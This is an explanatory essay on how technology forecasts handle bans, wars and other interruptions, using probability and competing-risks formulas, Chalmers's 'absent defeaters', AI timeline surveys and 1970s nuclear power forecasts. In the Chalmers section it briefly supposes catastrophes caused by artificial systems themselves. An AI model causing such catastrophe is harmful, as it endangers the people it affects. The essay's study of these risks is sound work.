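# How technology forecasts should handle the chance of deliberate prevention or catastrophe

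## Forecasts that assume nothing will interrupt progress

A technology forecast is an estimate of when people will be able to do something they cannot yet do, or of how likely they are to manage it by a given date. Forecasters usually extend trends in cost and performance, question specialists, or split a project into steps and guess how long each will take. They mostly leave out outside events that could halt the work, such as a ban, a war, or an economic collapse. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener were open about this in 1967, when they called their projections for the year 2000 "surprise-free", but many forecasters since have not said whether they make the same assumption.

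Suppose a specialist gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. She may mean 50% if nothing stops the work, or 50% after allowing for everything that could stop it. Someone who fully expects a worldwide ban next year could hold the first view and still put the overall chance close to zero.

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only under a stated condition, such as "no war and no ban". An unconditional forecast is the probability that something will happen, allowing for any people or events that could stop or delay it. An interruption is an event outside the technical work that stops or delays a technology. It can be deliberate prevention, where governments, firms, researchers or the public decide to stop, limit or delay the technology, or catastrophe, where a war, pandemic or other disaster has that effect without anyone intending it. A no-interruption clause is wording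 such as "if nothing stops it" or "if science continues undisrupted".

Climate scientists distinguish projections from predictions. On the World Bank's climate portal, a "projection", unlike a "prediction", depends on assumptions about future social, economic and technological developments that may never come true. A projection becomes a prediction when someone labels it "most likely". Technology forecasters have no such settled vocabulary, so when a forecast assumes that nothing will interrupt progress, they need to state that assumption alongside the number.

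### Converting one forecast into the other

The simplest conversion uses the law of total probability. It splits the future into cases that cannot overlap and that together cover everything, then weights the chance of arrival in each case by the chance of the case itself. With two cases, interruption and no interruption, it reads as follows (the upright bar means "given"):

P(arrival) = P(no interruption) × P(arrival | no interruption) + P(interruption) × P(arrival | interruption)

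Suppose a technology has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if nothing interrupts progress, and a 10% chance if something does. If the chance of an interruption before then is 20%, the unconditional forecast is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%.

The eight-point gap equals the chance of an interruption (20%) times the amount by which an interruption lowers the probability of arrival by 2050 (40 points, from 50% to 10%). Confusing the two forecasts does little harm when interruptions are unlikely or mild, because the forecasts are then nearly equal, but it is a serious mistake when interruptions are likely and severe. For example, if there is a 60% chance of an interruption that always prevents arrival by 2050, a conditional forecast of 50% corresponds to an unconditional forecast of 20%.

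People who make this correction in their heads tend to forget the last term. They multiply 50% by 80% and get 40%, which is correct only if an interrupted technology never arrives in time. In the first example, their answer is only two percentage points too low. But if the likely interruption is a short pause, after which the technology still has a 40% chance of arriving by the forecast date, the right answer is 48%.

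All these figures are for one fixed date. A later date leaves more time for a war or a ban, so a forecast covering many dates needs a hazard rate, which is the chance per year of an interruption, given that none has happened yet.

### Chalmers's "absent defeaters"

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers examined the statistician I. J. Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers defined "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" as one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He concluded that there will be AI++ before too long.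 By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades. He attached a no-interruption clause, "absent defeaters", to every premise and to the conclusion.

He defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. This definition rests on a principle, given in a footnote, that someone who is able to do a thing, wants to do it enough, and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So once the ability exists, only a lack of motive or unfavourable circumstances can prevent its use.

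Chalmers named disasters, disinclination and active prevention as possible defeaters. His examples of disasters include nuclear war, an accident with nanotechnology, and catastrophes caused by artificial systems themselves. Disinclination means that those able to take the next step do not want to. Most people might turn against the project as it neared success, or AI+ systems might not want to create successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way. Active prevention means that some people stop others by legal, financial or military means. Chalmers thought this entirely possible but doubted that it could succeed indefinitely. When he raised the subject with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, the consensus was that the American government would not attempt prevention, since holding back would make it more likely that a foreign power would build such systems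 first.

A forecast that assumes no interruption is still wrong if the technology fails for technical reasons. Human intelligence might lie near an upper limit, or each gain in intelligence might yield a smaller gain in the next generation. Chalmers treated these possibilities as objections to the argument itself. He also pointed out that if "defeater" meant anything that would prevent the outcome, the conclusion would be close to trivial. A no-interruption clause that broad would have the same problem, because "it will arrive unless something prevents it" is true of any technology, even an impossible one such as a perpetual motion machine.

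Chalmers gave no probability for the defeaters. He thought the motivational ones (disinclination and active prevention) were the most likely, but found it "far from obvious" that there would be any defeaters, and held that nothing within the study of AI could rule them out. In the same article, he put his credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one-half. He attached no condition to this figure, so it presumably already allows for nuclear war and prohibition, but this is not certain.

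Jesse Prinz, another philosopher, objected to the "absent defeaters" clause, and Chalmers recounts the objection in *The Singularity: A Reply*. Prinz started from Nick Bostrom's argument that we may well be living in a computer simulation, and suggested that whoever runs it would probably destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved and pose little danger to their makers. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons would destroy us first. Chalmers answered "perhaps so, perhaps not", and was content with the limited conclusion that holds absent defeaters.

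The two positions are compatible. Chalmers's conditional argument can be sound whether defeaters are likely or not, but the chance of AI++ depends on how likely they are. Suppose all three premises are certain and any defeater is fatal. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of escaping defeaters, the chance of AI++ is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If each step has a 60% chance, it is about 22%.

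### Feasible, built, used, allowed

Forecasters also differ in what they mean by "arrive". A technology is feasible when somebody knows how to make it work, but it may never be built, or it may be built and never widely used. Whether it is legal is a separate question.

Engineers might know how to make a driverless truck years before any firm pays for one, and haulage companies might need decades to replace their fleets. Government permission matters at all three of these stages, not only after them, because a government could forbid the research, the sale, or only the driving on public roads.

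Some forecasters ask only about feasibility. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told the researchers they surveyed to count a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, and to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A ban on selling the resulting technology would not make such a forecast wrong, even if the forecast did not explicitly assume uninterrupted progress. A reader who wants the chance that the technology will be in daily use needs to adjust the forecast for possible interruptions and for the gap between feasibility and adoption.

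An AI capability can exist long before it changes society. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and when it has measurable effects on society. They cite research on the electrification of American factories, where productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software can spread much faster, and they warn against assuming that the old gaps will hold for AI. They add that a company might have artificial general intelligence (AGI, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level) while legal, regulatory or strategic constraints keep it from everyone else. On their account, a computer scientist who expects AGI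 by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

### Stops, delays and failures

The effect of an interruption on a forecast depends on how long it lasts. If a technology is sure to arrive eventually when left alone, but there is a 30% chance that a permanent ban comes first, the unconditional forecast can never rise above 70%, however distant the date. If the ban lasts only ten years and work then resumes where it left off, the technology is delayed by a decade, and for distant dates the unconditional forecast converges with the one that assumes no interruption. A moratorium, a halt that ends when someone decides to end it or when a set term runs out, can prove temporary or permanent, and often nobody knows at the start which it will be.

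Delay alone does not refute a forecast that gives no date. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He reasoned that general progress eventually makes even a neglected route so easy that a tiny effort suffices. The conjecture also assumes no interruption, but only to development as a whole. A ban on a single technology leaves this condition intact because other research continues, so the ban would have to last forever to refute the conjecture. Bostrom added that obtaining a capability does not imply that anyone will use it.

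When a forecast has a deadline, even a short delay can change whether it comes true. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats deliberate stalling and derailment by war, pandemic or depression as separate factors. It argues that brief setbacks matter because transformative AGI, if it arrives by 2043, will probably arrive near the end of the period, when a few years' delay would push it past the deadline.

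Commercial failure is different from deliberate prevention or catastrophe, so a good conditional forecast of whether a machine will come into use already allows for the chance that a firm will drop it because it costs more to run than customers will pay. Chalmers's term "disinclination" is ambiguous here, since it could cover both a public that decides to hold back from a technology, which is deliberate prevention, and a public that merely finds it not worth the money. Actual cases can be even harder to classify. If safety rules raise costs until a product is unprofitable, the forecaster has to ask whether the project would have gone ahead without them.

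Sarma and colleagues list several possible causes of another AI "winter", a period when research slows: a technical plateau, shortages of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. Anyone converting a forecast that assumes no interruption into an unconditional one has to separate these causes, because the forecaster should already have accounted for a plateau but probably not for regulation.

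### Why forecasters use the clause, and how it gets lost

Setting interruptions aside is useful because it isolates a technical question that specialists can answer, or at least argue about with evidence. Experts in a technology are seldom experts in politics or war, and Grace and colleagues say their own respondents might lack expertise in the non-technical factors that influence AI's course. It therefore makes sense to ask engineers about the technology and to get the odds of a war from other people.

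Conditional forecasts also suit decision-makers. A minister considering a moratorium needs to know what would happen without one, and a forecast that already includes a guess about her decision is not much help. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because the numbers do not show how a decision would change the outcome. They recommend asking how timelines would shift under different policies.

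A clause assuming no interruption causes problems even when everybody remembers it. Grace and colleagues asked for predictions assuming that science continues "without major negative disruption", and one respondent may count a recession or a strict licensing law as major while another does not. Their answers then rest on different conditions, and no later correction can fully remove the difference.

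The usual error is to repeat a forecast's number without its condition. The combined forecast in that survey was a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, and the abstract makes this conditional with the words "If science continues undisrupted". TIME (2024) kept a version of the condition when it reported the results. The technology news site VentureBeat kept it in the article but left it out of the headline. Sarma and colleagues also omit it, both in their summary and in their chapter on methods, when they give the 2047 date. Their introduction warns that their own analysis largely assumes that current investment and improvement will persist, but a planner who reads only the summary will miss that warning.

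Readers can also make the opposite mistake and count the same risk twice. If they know that technology forecasts often leave out bans and wars, they may lower an estimate that already allows for them. Readers could easily do this with Chalmers's "over one-half", because he defined his defeaters carefully but didn't say whether the number allowed for them.

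## Combining the pace of progress with the risk of interruption

The two-case conversion works for one date at a time. A forecast that covers many years has to treat arrival and interruption as events that could each happen at any moment, with the outcome depending on which comes first. Statisticians call these competing risks, and many of their examples come from medicine. A patient who dies of a heart attack cannot have a stroke afterwards, as Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*. The same can be true of technologies. If every government permanently outlaws a product before its launch, no firm will launch it, but a ban after the launch comes too late to prevent it.

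### Two hazards and one formula

To work with competing risks, a forecaster also gives arrival a hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the technology arrives if it has not arrived yet. Hazards add up over time, but the probability of the event grows more slowly than their sum. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard that lasts a year. The monthly rates sum to 0.12, but the chance of the event within the year is only about 11%, because an event that happened in March cannot happen for the first time in October. In general, a constant yearly hazard h gives a probability of 1 − e^(−ht) after t years, where e is about 2.718.

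A hypothetical technology has an arrival hazard of 10% a year, and a permanent interruption, such as a lasting worldwide ban, has a hazard of 3% a year. Both rates are constant, and the two risks are independent, so knowing when one would occur doesn't help predict when the other would.

If nothing could interrupt the work, the chance of arrival within ten years would be 1 − e^(−0.1 × 10), or 63%. The unconditional forecast needs the chance that arrival comes first and also comes by year t:

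P(arrival first, by year t) = a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t))

Here a is the arrival hazard and b is the interruption hazard. Their sum is the rate at which one or the other happens, so the chance that either has happened by year t is 1 − e^(−(a + b)t). The chance that the first to happen is arrival is a/(a + b). In the example, the hazards sum to 13% a year, which gives a 73% chance that one of the two events happens within ten years. The chance that this event is arrival is 10/13, or 77%. Multiplying the two gives an unconditional forecast of 56%.

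Given enough time, either the technology will arrive (a 77% chance) or deliberate prevention or a catastrophe will stop it for good (a 23% chance).

| Years from now | Arrived, if interruption were impossible | Arrived, with interruption possible | Interrupted first | Neither yet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39% | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| 10 | 63% | 56% | 17% | 27% |
| 20 | 86% | 71% | 21% | 7% |
| 50 | 99% | 77% | 23% | under 1% |

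The two forecasts differ by less than three percentage points at five years but by more than twenty at fifty. A reader who confuses them at fifty years would think the technology is almost certain to arrive, when there is a one-in-four chance that it never will.

Multiplying the 63% by the chance of getting through ten years without an interruption (e^(−0.3), or 74%) gives 47%, which is nine points too low. The error comes from counting a technology that arrived in year three as prevented by a ban in year eight. Dropping the last term of the two-case conversion is the same mistake.

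Constant hazards are a simplification. Many technologies have almost no chance of arriving in the next few years, because too much work remains, while a war or a ban could come at any time. Suppose that the technology in the example cannot arrive at all for ten years and only then has an arrival hazard of 10% a year. It has to get through the first decade uninterrupted (74%) and then win the race from there (77%), so its chance of ever arriving falls to 57%. When hazards vary, the general method is to take each moment in turn, multiply the arrival hazard at that moment by the chance that neither event has happened yet, and add up the results:

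P(arrival first, by year t) = ∫₀ᵗ a(u) × S(u) du

Here a(u) is the arrival hazard at time u, and S(u) is the chance that neither arrival nor interruption has happened by then.

Medical records show how large the error can be. Sørensen and colleagues followed 156,245 Danish patients after a first blood clot in a vein and estimated how many would have a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal cardiovascular illness within ten years. A standard technique, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, drops patients who die of something else and assumes that they would have faced the same risk as those still in the study. It put the ten-year risk at 30.7%. When the researchers took into account that patients who died of other causes could no longer have any of these events, the estimate fell to 23.5%. In a comparison group from the general population, where fewer people died of other causes, the two estimates were closer,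 at 23.2% and 20.2%.

### Three medians

Forecasters often report a median, the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The example has three dates that someone could reasonably call the median:

- If interruption were impossible, the chance would reach 50% after 6.9 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.10).
- With interruption possible, the unconditional chance reaches 50% after 8.1 years.
- Among only those futures in which the technology arrives, half of the arrivals come within 5.3 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.13).

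The 5.3-year figure is the shortest of these because it excludes futures in which an interruption comes first, and those are mostly futures in which the technology would have arrived late. A technology due in year 2 has a 94% chance of arriving before any interruption, compared with 55% for one due in year 20 and 30% for one due in year 40. The remaining arrivals are therefore earlier on average, even though the risk of interruption does not speed up development.

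This effect grows stronger as the risk of interruption rises. If the interruption hazard rises from 3% to 10% a year, the median arrival time among futures in which the technology arrives drops to 3.5 years, even though the technology now has only a 50% chance of ever arriving. If the hazard rises any further, the unconditional forecast has no median, because the chance of arrival never reaches 50%.

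In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* (2018), Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the mathematical foundations of AI, complained that he had often heard people ask for a median AGI date "conditioned on" no other collapse of civilisation happening first. He imagined a forecaster, Alice, who would think AGI equally likely to arrive at any time in the next hundred years if she ignored other disasters. She also thinks that, without AGI, a nuclear war that wipes out humanity is certain within the same hundred years and equally likely at any time. If she ignores nuclear war, her median for AGI is 50 years. If she conditions on no nuclear war happening first, Garrabrant gives her median as 33 years, but that is the mean, and the median is 29. Her unconditional chance of AGI reaches 50% only at the end of the hundred years.

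Garrabrant thought that most people interpret the question as if other disasters "were magically not a thing", and that this is the more useful question anyway. But some people answer the literal question, so a survey can average answers of both kinds. To fix this, he proposed a procedure that draws a possible future from Alice's beliefs. If that future ends in nuclear war in, say, year 30, the procedure draws another from the futures in which neither nuclear war nor AGI has happened by year 30, and it repeats this until a future ends in AGI. The resulting dates have a median of 50 years, because the procedure resumes an interrupted forecast from the moment of interruption instead of discarding it.

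### When an interruption only causes a delay

Few interruptions are permanent. Suppose that in the running example the interruption is a five-year pause, which can happen only once, and that afterwards the work resumes with the same 10% arrival hazard as before. The technology now has two ways to arrive by year t. It can arrive before any pause, or it can arrive after the pause has ended:

P(arrival by year t) = P(arrival first, by year t) + ∫₀^(t−d) b e^(−(a+b)s) × (1 − e^(−a(t−d−s))) ds

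The pause begins in year s and lasts d years. For each possible starting date, the integral multiplies the chance that a pause begins then, before the technology has arrived, by the chance that the technology arrives in the time left after the pause. The integral adds nothing unless t is greater than d.

If the interruption is a five-year pause rather than a permanent stop, the ten-year forecast rises only from 56% to 59%, but the twenty-year forecast rises from 71% to 83%. The fifty-year forecast is 99%, the same as if interruption were impossible, and there is no longer a 23% chance that the technology never arrives. The median wait is 7.8 years. The average wait rises from 10 years without interruption to about 11.2, because a 23% chance of a five-year delay adds 1.2 years on average.

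The length of a pause affects the forecast only if the pause could end before the deadline. If the pause lasts ten years, the ten-year forecast is 56%, the same as with a permanent ban, because any pause that starts within the decade also outlasts it. The twenty-year forecast is 78% with a ten-year pause and 71% with a permanent ban. A forecaster with a near deadline can therefore skip the hard question of whether a moratorium will ever end.

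A reader who commented on Garrabrant's essay showed that a forecast made "given no catastrophe" can move to an earlier date when a possible disaster gets worse. He imagined forecasting the first human landing on another planet, then making a possible disaster steadily worse. The expected date gets later, as it should, until the disaster is bad enough to count as a catastrophe. The forecaster then excludes every future that contains it, and the expected date suddenly becomes earlier. The same thing happens in the running example. As the pause lengthens, the median rises from 6.9 years to 8.1. If the forecaster then relabels the pause as a catastrophe and discards the futures in which it comes first, the median falls to 5.3.

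A forecast that assumes work resumes exactly where it left off can underestimate or overestimate the delay from an interruption. A war might destroy laboratories and scatter their staff, causing a delay longer than the war itself. A pause might cause a delay shorter than the pause if something the researchers need keeps accumulating during it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a final stretch of AI development that would take 18 months at full speed. It assumes that research capacity doubles every year, even during a pause, because companies keep installing chips. A twelve-month pause at the start would then delay the end of the stretch by only about five months.

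The length of a pause may also depend on what happens during it. In one of Gan's examples, two rival countries have good reason to keep to an agreed pause for about 19 months. After that, the growing stock of chips would let a country that cheated catch up so quickly that the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth to them. A forecaster who assumed a five-year pause would need a reason to think such an agreement could last that long.

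### When faster progress makes a ban more likely

So far we have assumed that the two risks are independent, which is convenient but often implausible. A technology that is about to work frightens people more than one that is decades away, and it also attracts more money and more government attention.

Imagine two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, engineers have a 90% chance of success by the forecast date if nobody stops them, and there is a 50% chance of a ban. In the slow world, those chances are 30% and 10%. A ban always prevents the technology from arriving, and within each world, whether a ban happens is independent of whether the engineers would otherwise succeed.

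If bans were impossible, the chance of arrival would be 60%, the average of 90% in the fast world and 30% in the slow world. The unconditional forecast is the average after multiplying each figure by that world's chance of avoiding a ban. The fast world gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% and the slow world gives 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, so the forecast is 36%.

The chance that no ban occurs is 50% in the fast world and 90% in the slow one, or 70% overall. The chance of arrival given that no ban occurs is 36/70, or 51%, and multiplying it by 70% gives the correct answer of 36%. Many people would instead multiply the 60% by 70% and wrongly get 42%.

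Multiplication after averaging gives the wrong answer because it ignores the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together:

P(arrival) = average technical chance × average chance of no ban + covariance of the two

In the fast world, the technical chance is 30 points above average and the chance of escaping a ban is 20 points below average. The slow world is the reverse. The covariance is therefore −0.3 × 0.2, or minus six points, which lowers the combined chance from 42% to 36%.

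The error can also go the other way. Governments may find it easiest to ban a technology that is making little progress, because no industry will fight for it. If the chance of a ban were 10% in the fast world and 50% in the slow world, the covariance would be plus six points and the unconditional forecast would be 48%.

Progress and interruption sometimes have a common cause. Another reader of *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes* gave the example of military conflict, which raises the risk of nuclear war and also speeds up computing. The US army wanted ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables. A forecaster who expects an arms race should raise their estimates of both the risk of nuclear war and the pace of progress in computing. Similarly, when a forecast multiplies a long chain of probabilities, as *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* does, each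 one has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded.

### Observing no ban and removing the possibility of one

The question "how likely is it if there is no ban?" can mean two things, and the answers differ. Someone who learns that no ban happened should forecast 51%. A ban was much more likely in the fast world, so learning that none happened lowers their probability of being in that world from 50% to 36%, which lowers their forecast too. The 60% applies when someone imagines making a ban impossible, since that gives them no information about which world they are in.

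Epidemiologists face the same distinction when they study prostate cancer in men who may die of heart disease first. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, distinguish the risk "under elimination" of competing events, which is the risk if every death from heart disease had been prevented, from the risk "without elimination", where those deaths still occur. In the example of the two worlds, the 60% is the chance under elimination and the 36% is the chance without it. The 51% is a third quantity, because it describes only the futures that happened to escape a ban.

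The blogger Dynomight makes a similar point about vitamin D in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), which criticises the idea that governments should choose policies by betting markets. People with high levels of vitamin D are less likely to die, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself helps only a little. A bettor should still pay less for a contract on the death of someone with high vitamin D. The price is a good conditional forecast, but it is a poor guide to whether anyone should take the pills. A minister would make the same mistake by treating 51% as the chance that the technology arrives if the government promises never to ban it, since such a promise would raise the chance from 36% to 60%.

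Some forecasting tools now separate the two questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells users to ask for a conditional forecast when they want to know what follows if the world turns out a certain way, and to use a separate function when they control the condition.

For most technology forecasts, specialists probably have in mind the figure with interruptions removed. An engineer who sets politics aside is thinking about laboratory work, and is unlikely to reason that the absence of a ban suggests disappointing progress. The law of total probability needs the probability given no ban, which is 51%, so a reader who uses the engineer's 60% will get 42%, which is too high. The reader has to ask the engineer for separate estimates for fast and slow progress, and then ask somebody else how likely a ban is in each case.

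Forecasters who assume no interruption also have to imagine why none occurs, because the reason would affect how fast the technology develops. Governments might fail to ban a technology because they trust its makers, or because they are at war and want it as a weapon.

### What the historical record cannot settle

Counts of past outcomes may not show whether bans tend to fall on fast technologies or slow ones. Suppose that of a hundred past technologies, 36 arrived by some deadline, 30 were banned, and 34 neither arrived nor were banned. The fast and slow worlds above would produce these counts, but so would a simpler world in which every technology had the same 51% technical chance of arriving by the deadline and an independent 30% risk of a ban.

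The record gives no reason to prefer either story, but they imply different shares of the banned technologies that would have arrived in time without the bans. In the simple story, the share is 51%. In the story of two worlds, it is 80%, because most of the banned technologies were fast ones.

The statistician Anastasios Tsiatis proved that this problem is general in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks* (1975). He considered laboratory animals that could die from any of several causes. Researchers can observe when each animal dies and what kills it, but they often want to know how long it would have lived if only one cause had existed. Tsiatis showed that for any record of times and causes of death, however the causes interact, some set of independent risks would produce exactly the same record. A model with independent risks can therefore fit the data perfectly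 and still be wrong. Observing more animals would not help, because the theorem holds even when the true frequencies are known exactly.

He also showed that the error can be large. In one example, the first cause acting alone has a hazard of 0.1 per unit of time, the same as the arrival hazard used above. The second has a hazard of 0.2, and Tsiatis linked the two so that the individuals who escaped the second cause for longest were most exposed to the first. If the first cause were the only one, the chance of it occurring by time 10 would be 63%. With a linking term of 0.02, an analyst who had perfect data but assumed independence would calculate 86%.

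The data limit how wrong an estimate of the chance of arrival without interruption can be. Bedford and Meilijson discuss the same problem for machines that can fail in two ways in *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, and credit Peterson with the tightest bounds that the data allow at any one date. In the invented record of a hundred technologies, at least 36 would have arrived without bans, because that many arrived anyway. At most 66 would have, if every banned technology had been on course to arrive. In the running example, which has constant hazards, the ten-year chance of arrival without interruption is between 56% and 73%.

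Extra information can narrow the range further. James Heckman and Bo Honoré proved in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) that, for two standard families of statistical model, data on the characteristics of each case can overturn the negative result. A historian of technology might use research budgets, if they affected the speed of progress in some technologies more than in others. But this works only if the model is right, and it would be hard to tell whether it is from a few dozen very different technologies.

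Estimating when a banned technology would have arrived therefore requires evidence beyond the list of dates and bans. Engineers' records might show how close a prototype was, and a country without the ban might have continued the work. Some statisticians distrust such estimates altogether. *Understanding competing risks* reports the objection that an event time nobody could ever observe is too hypothetical to be plausible. The objection is weaker when a moratorium later ends, although work then resumes with different tools and costs.

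Unconditional forecasts need less evidence than the conditional forecasts that technologists usually publish, which cannot be made from historical data alone. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* (Beyersmann, Schmoor and Schumacher, 2025) explains that researchers can estimate the hazard of one event among the cases still running by treating a case as leaving the study when a competing event occurs. They don't need to assume that the events are independent, but the result does not tell them what would have happened without the competing event. A forecaster can likewise count how many unfinished technologies arrive each year and how many are banned, then put both rates into the formula to get an unconditional forecast. The forecast will hold for new technologies if they resemble the old ones, which is a large but familiar assumption.

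### From an unconditional forecast to a conditional one

Sometimes a researcher has an unconditional estimate but needs a conditional one. The economist Matt Clancy had this problem in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), where he examined whether speeding up science would do more good than harm, given that it might also bring forward engineered pandemics. He took his pandemic risks from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists debated with superforecasters, people with a strong record on short-term questions. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the median biosecurity expert gave a 10.25% chance.

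These figures were unconditional, but Clancy's economic model covered only a world that still resembles the present one. A forecaster might give a low chance of a pandemic by 2100 because engineered viruses seem unlikely to do so much damage, or because AI seems likely to transform the world first, and Clancy needed to separate these two reasons.

He first estimated the chance that the present kind of world ends before 2100. He added the chance of human extinction from causes other than engineered pathogens to the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year, which he took as a sign of transformative AI. The total was 3.65% for superforecasters (0.9% plus 2.75%) and 30.1% for experts (5.1% plus 25%). He spread each total evenly over the years to 2100 and assumed that no engineered pandemic would occur after the present kind of world ended. He then divided each pandemic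 forecast by the chance that the present kind of world lasts to the forecast date. This raised the superforecasters' figure for 2100 from 4% to 4.16% and the experts' from 10.25% to 14.62%.

The conversion also makes the annual risk fall less steeply over time. In the experts' original forecasts, it falls from 0.35% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.05% afterwards. After the conversion, it falls from about 0.41% to 0.13%. The original figure for the later decades was lower partly because it included the chance that the world would no longer be recognisable.

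Clancy's division overcorrects slightly, for the same reason that the 47% in the running example was too low. He assumes that no pandemic occurs in any future transformed by 2100, but a pandemic could strike in 2040 and the transformation could follow in 2070. With constant, independent hazards, the experts' 10.25% corresponds to a pandemic hazard of about 0.17% a year, or about a 12% chance of a pandemic by 2100 if no transformation could come first. For superforecasters the correction is tiny, because they thought a transformation unlikely. Clancy considered higher pandemic risks the cautious choice because they count against faster science.

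The experts' figure also combines the beliefs of two different groups, since the growth forecast came from the tournament's AI experts and the pandemic forecast from its 14 biosecurity experts. The risks may not be independent either. Clancy notes that AI could make it easier for people without specialist training to build biological weapons. If so, an engineered pandemic in the years before any transformation is most likely in the futures where AI advances fastest. The risk of a pandemic would then be lower without rapid AI progress, and neither 12% nor 14.62% reflects that.

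## Nuclear power: forecasts for 2000 and what was built

Few technologies have left such full records of the forecasts, the outcome and the reasons people gave at the time as nuclear power. In the 1970s, governments and international agencies forecast how much nuclear power the world would have in 2000, and official statistics now show how much it had. The forecasters knew that regulation and public opposition might limit its growth. When American utilities abandoned a hundred reactors, the US government investigated why.

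### Ten times too high

In 1975 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for civil nuclear power, published one of the boldest forecasts, Goodman and Krymm's *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*. Its "reference case" was about 3,600 gigawatts (GW) of nuclear capacity in 2000, close to 40% of the world's total generating capacity. A gigawatt is a billion watts, a little less than the output of one large reactor. Its "hypothetical accelerated case" was 5,300 GW, which assumed that utilities would choose power stations on cost alone and that every constraint specific to nuclear power would disappear within ten years. At the end of 2000, according to the IAEA, the world had 438 reactors with a total capacity of 351 GW.

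Goodman and Krymm also printed a December 1974 forecast by the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The AEC expected the United States to have between 850 and 1,400 GW of nuclear capacity in 2000. The country ended that year with 98 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) table *Nuclear Power Plant Operations, 1957-2011*.

Forecasts for other rich countries were also far too high. In *Survival of the Nuclear Industry in the United States and Abroad* (1984), the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment collected successive forecasts for members of the OECD, a group of industrialised countries. The forecast of nuclear capacity in 2000 fell from 2,079 GW in 1975 to 455 GW in 1982. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 300 GW, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA, 2001), and even that figure includes countries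 that joined the OECD after 1975.

| Forecast for 2000 | Made in | Forecast (GW) | Actual (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, IAEA accelerated case | 1975 | 5,300 | 351 |
| World, IAEA reference case | 1975 | 3,600 | 351 |
| World, AEC | 1974 | 2,450–3,950 | 351 |
| United States, AEC | 1974 | 850–1,400 | 98 |
| OECD | 1975 | 2,079 | about 300 |
| OECD | 1980 | 855 | about 300 |
| OECD | 1982 | 455 | about 300 |

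Goodman and Krymm had good reason to distrust such numbers, because they also listed twelve years of forecasts for American capacity in 1980:

| Year of forecast | US capacity forecast for 1980 (GW) |
|---|---|
| 1962 | 40 |
| 1964 | 75 |
| 1966 | 95 |
| 1967 | 145 |
| 1970 | 150 |
| 1971 | 151 |
| 1972 | 132 |
| 1974 | 102 |

The actual figure for 1980 was 52 GW. The oldest forecast, made 18 years ahead, was the closest, and the one made only six years ahead was almost double the outcome. In the late 1960s forecasters took a boom in orders as a guide to the next decade, and by 1974 they had only partly corrected the mistake.

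### Constraints that nobody could quantify

Goodman and Krymm wrote that a realistic forecast had to allow for several constraints that "cannot at present be quantified", among them licensing and regulation, public attitudes and each government's commitment to nuclear power. They added that the effect of safety concerns on public acceptance, and any resulting delays, remained to be seen.

Goodman and Krymm still published a reference case. They used national experts' estimates for OECD countries and, where they could get them, official plans for the centrally planned economies. They added no allowance of their own for public opposition and did not say how much, if any, the experts and planners had already included.

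Goodman and Krymm's accelerated case comes close to a conditional forecast, since it explicitly removes the constraints specific to nuclear power. The reference case is 1,700 GW lower, which suggests that the constraints would reduce capacity by about a third. Actual capacity was 90% below the reference case. Goodman and Krymm wrote that caution called for a probable minimum and a probable maximum, and offered these two cases on that basis. Neither case went below 3,600 GW, so readers could not tell how low capacity might be if the unquantified constraints turned out to be severe.

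The forecasters also misjudged how the oil crisis would affect nuclear power. The price of crude oil had quadrupled within three months in the winter of 1973–74, and they thought this had made the economic case for nuclear power quite clear. They did not expect even a one-third fall in fossil fuel prices to change their estimates much. But expensive oil also raised electricity prices and slowed the economy, so utilities expected to sell less electricity and needed fewer power stations of any kind.

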